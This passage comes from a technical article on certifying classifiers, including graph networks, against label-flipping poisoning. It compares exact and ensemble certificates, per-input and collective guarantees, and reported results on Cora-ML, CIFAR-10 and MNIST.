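The programme has three yes-or-no variables for every training label, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Later papers give different limits on how large a problem LabelCert can practically handle. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* puts the limit at a few hundred training examples, while *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts it at 20 to 40 labels and two classes. LabelCert's own experiments mostly used 10 labels per class.

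One of those experiments used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, a network of papers linked by citations. With one of the 20 labels flipped, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the best graph network, 52.8% for another, and 22.7% for a network that ignored the citations. Links between papers apparently help to reduce the effect of a false label.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* divides the labels among models instead, and handles much larger graphs. On the two-class Cora-ML data, it reached a certified accuracy of 66.5% at a 5% flip rate, against LabelCert's 68.7%. At 10%, it reached 36.2%, against LabelCert's 32.6%. No method can certify a higher accuracy than an exact certificate for the same model, so the higher result at 10% must come from using different models.

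ScaLabelCert, from April 2026, computes exact certificates quickly by restricting how the network trains. Each training label must make a fixed contribution to the score, as in the earlier example of an SVM with a strong penalty on large weights. Kernel regression also meets this requirement. Sorting the contributions gives the smallest set of flips that changes the prediction, and the certificate is one less than the size of that set. With several classes, the method finds the fewest flips that would raise each other class above the originally predicted one, and takes the smallest of these numbers. Once the kernel is known, the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of training examples.

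The guarantee holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's output differs from the kernel machine's by an amount that shrinks as the network gets wider, so a certificate for a moderately wide network is an approximation. Other certificates work for ordinary networks by tracking the range of values that each weight could take during training, but these ranges can widen so quickly that the certificates become useless after a few training steps.

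### Counting what each vote costs

EnsembleCert, introduced in the same paper as ScaLabelCert, drops the assumption that one flip is enough to control a model's vote. It calculates how many flips it would take to move each model's vote to each class, then uses those counts to find the fewest flips that would overturn the result.

Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the winner keeps ties. The attacker has to switch three votes, so Levine and Feizi's formula gives a certificate of 2 flips. If the three easiest votes to switch take 20, 25 and 30 flips, the attacker needs 75, and the certificate rises to 74. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the winner to a third class, which narrows the lead by only one vote but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that takes the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, and the solving time here grows with the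 square of the number of models.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports median certified robustness, the largest number of label flips under which half of the correctly classified test inputs provably keep their prediction. Levine and Feizi use a slightly stricter median, which requires half of all test inputs to be both correctly classified and certified. The table gives EnsembleCert's results for very wide networks trained with a squared loss and a strong penalty on large weights.

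| Data | Few models | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 models) | 173 flips (1,000 models) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 models) | 82 flips (1,200 models) |

On CIFAR-10, the median number of certified label flips was 26.5% higher with ten models than with 1,000. According to the paper, this challenges the idea that strong certificates require dividing the data into very many parts.

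The challenge is fair for these networks, but others have better certificates. With features from the same source, Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had a median certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, and their 1,200 models had one of 485 on MNIST. The strong penalty probably leaves a network too little to learn from when it has only about 50 labels. With a much weaker penalty on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of models, as Levine and Feizi's approach would suggest.

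Training a single model on all the data gave the best guarantees when the attacker could flip many labels. On CIFAR-10, a single wide network still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. A vote among 1,000 models can't certify any prediction beyond 500 flips under Levine and Feizi's formula.

### One set of flips for every input

All the certified accuracies so far assume that the attacker can choose a new set of flips for each test input, as Levine and Feizi state. This is the right assumption for someone contesting a single loan decision. An availability attacker, however, trains the classifier only once and has to use the same set of flips for all test inputs.

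A vote among three models, A, B and C, shows the difference. Each gets two of three test inputs right:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Input 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Input 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

An attacker can change any one of these results by taking control of one suitable model, so certified accuracy at one flip is zero. But an attacker who controls A can change the results only for inputs 1 and 2, because B and C still outvote A on input 3. Controlling B or C likewise leaves one input unaffected. At least a third of the answers therefore stay correct after any single flip.

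A collective certificate gives the minimum number of predictions that will stay the same however an attacker chooses a single set of flips for all test inputs. LabelCert's exact version adds a yes-or-no variable for each test input and searches for the flips that change the most predictions. With four of the 20 Cora-ML labels flipped, the per-input method certified no predictions for any graph network in the comparison, while the collective method certified more than 40% for each.

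Because the collective certificate is exact, the solver also finds the attack that causes the maximum damage. The table shows the largest share of predictions that any attack could change, averaged over five random choices of training labels. GCN stands for graph convolutional network, a common kind of graph network.

| Cora-ML labels flipped | GCN | Linear version | Network without links |
|---|---|---|---|
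| 1 of 20 | 13.6% | 11.2% | 34.0% |
| 2 of 20 | 44.4% | 36.8% | 56.0% |
| 3 of 20 | 53.2% | 50.4% | 60.0% |

Some of the changed predictions were wrong to begin with, so the rise in error is at most the share of predictions changed. The damage then levels off. Going from four flips to five changed only another 0.8% of the linear version's predictions and none of the GCN's. Nobody has fully explained why. Each test used only 50 papers, so one paper accounts for 2 percentage points in a single run.

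Nothing comparable exists for large datasets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) mentions Hash Bagging, a method meant to improve the collective robustness of voting.

For one unusual classifier, the two kinds of certificate coincide. Levine and Feizi grouped images of the digits 1 and 7 into two clusters without looking at the labels, and used the labels only to decide which cluster was which. Every image has a certificate of 5,952 flips, which is half the difference between the number of labels that agreed with that decision and the number that disagreed, rounded down. This implies that 12,456 of the 13,007 labels agreed and 551 disagreed. Flipping up to 5,952 labels (45.8%) cannot change any prediction, so the error stays at 4.5%. One more flip can swap the names of the clusters, which would raise the error to 95.5%.

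This is far below the general bound of twice the flip rate, which must also hold for much harder data. It also comes with more errors on clean labels than the RBF SVM in an earlier experiment, which got only 0.8% of these digits wrong.

### The distance between attacks and certificates

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own smoothed classifier for the digits 1 and 7 by flipping the labels that contributed most to each test image's score. The accuracy that remained was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, and the gap narrowed as $q$ decreased. With $q = 0.3$ and 500 flips, the certified accuracy is 74.7%, so the accuracy under the worst possible choice of flips lies between that and about 85%.

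Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the true worst case to be nearer the attack's figure than the proven limit, because the Chernoff bound may overstate the losing answer's share of the vote. Their formula for converting votes into flips is also loose. An exact count would certify about twice as many flips for the same share, but takes more computation. Both figures are for an attacker who can choose new flips for each image, so the damage from one set of 500 flips could be much smaller.

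For overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, the gap between the proven limits and the measured damage is far greater. Levine and Feizi's best median certificate limits the error to 50% when the attacker flips 392 labels, or 0.8% of the training set. When Horváth and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, their network's error rose only from 6.3% to 13.4%. The models differ, and a better attack could do more harm. No certificate described here covers a 10% flip rate on CIFAR-10, so none rules out an attack that makes a classifier useless at that rate.
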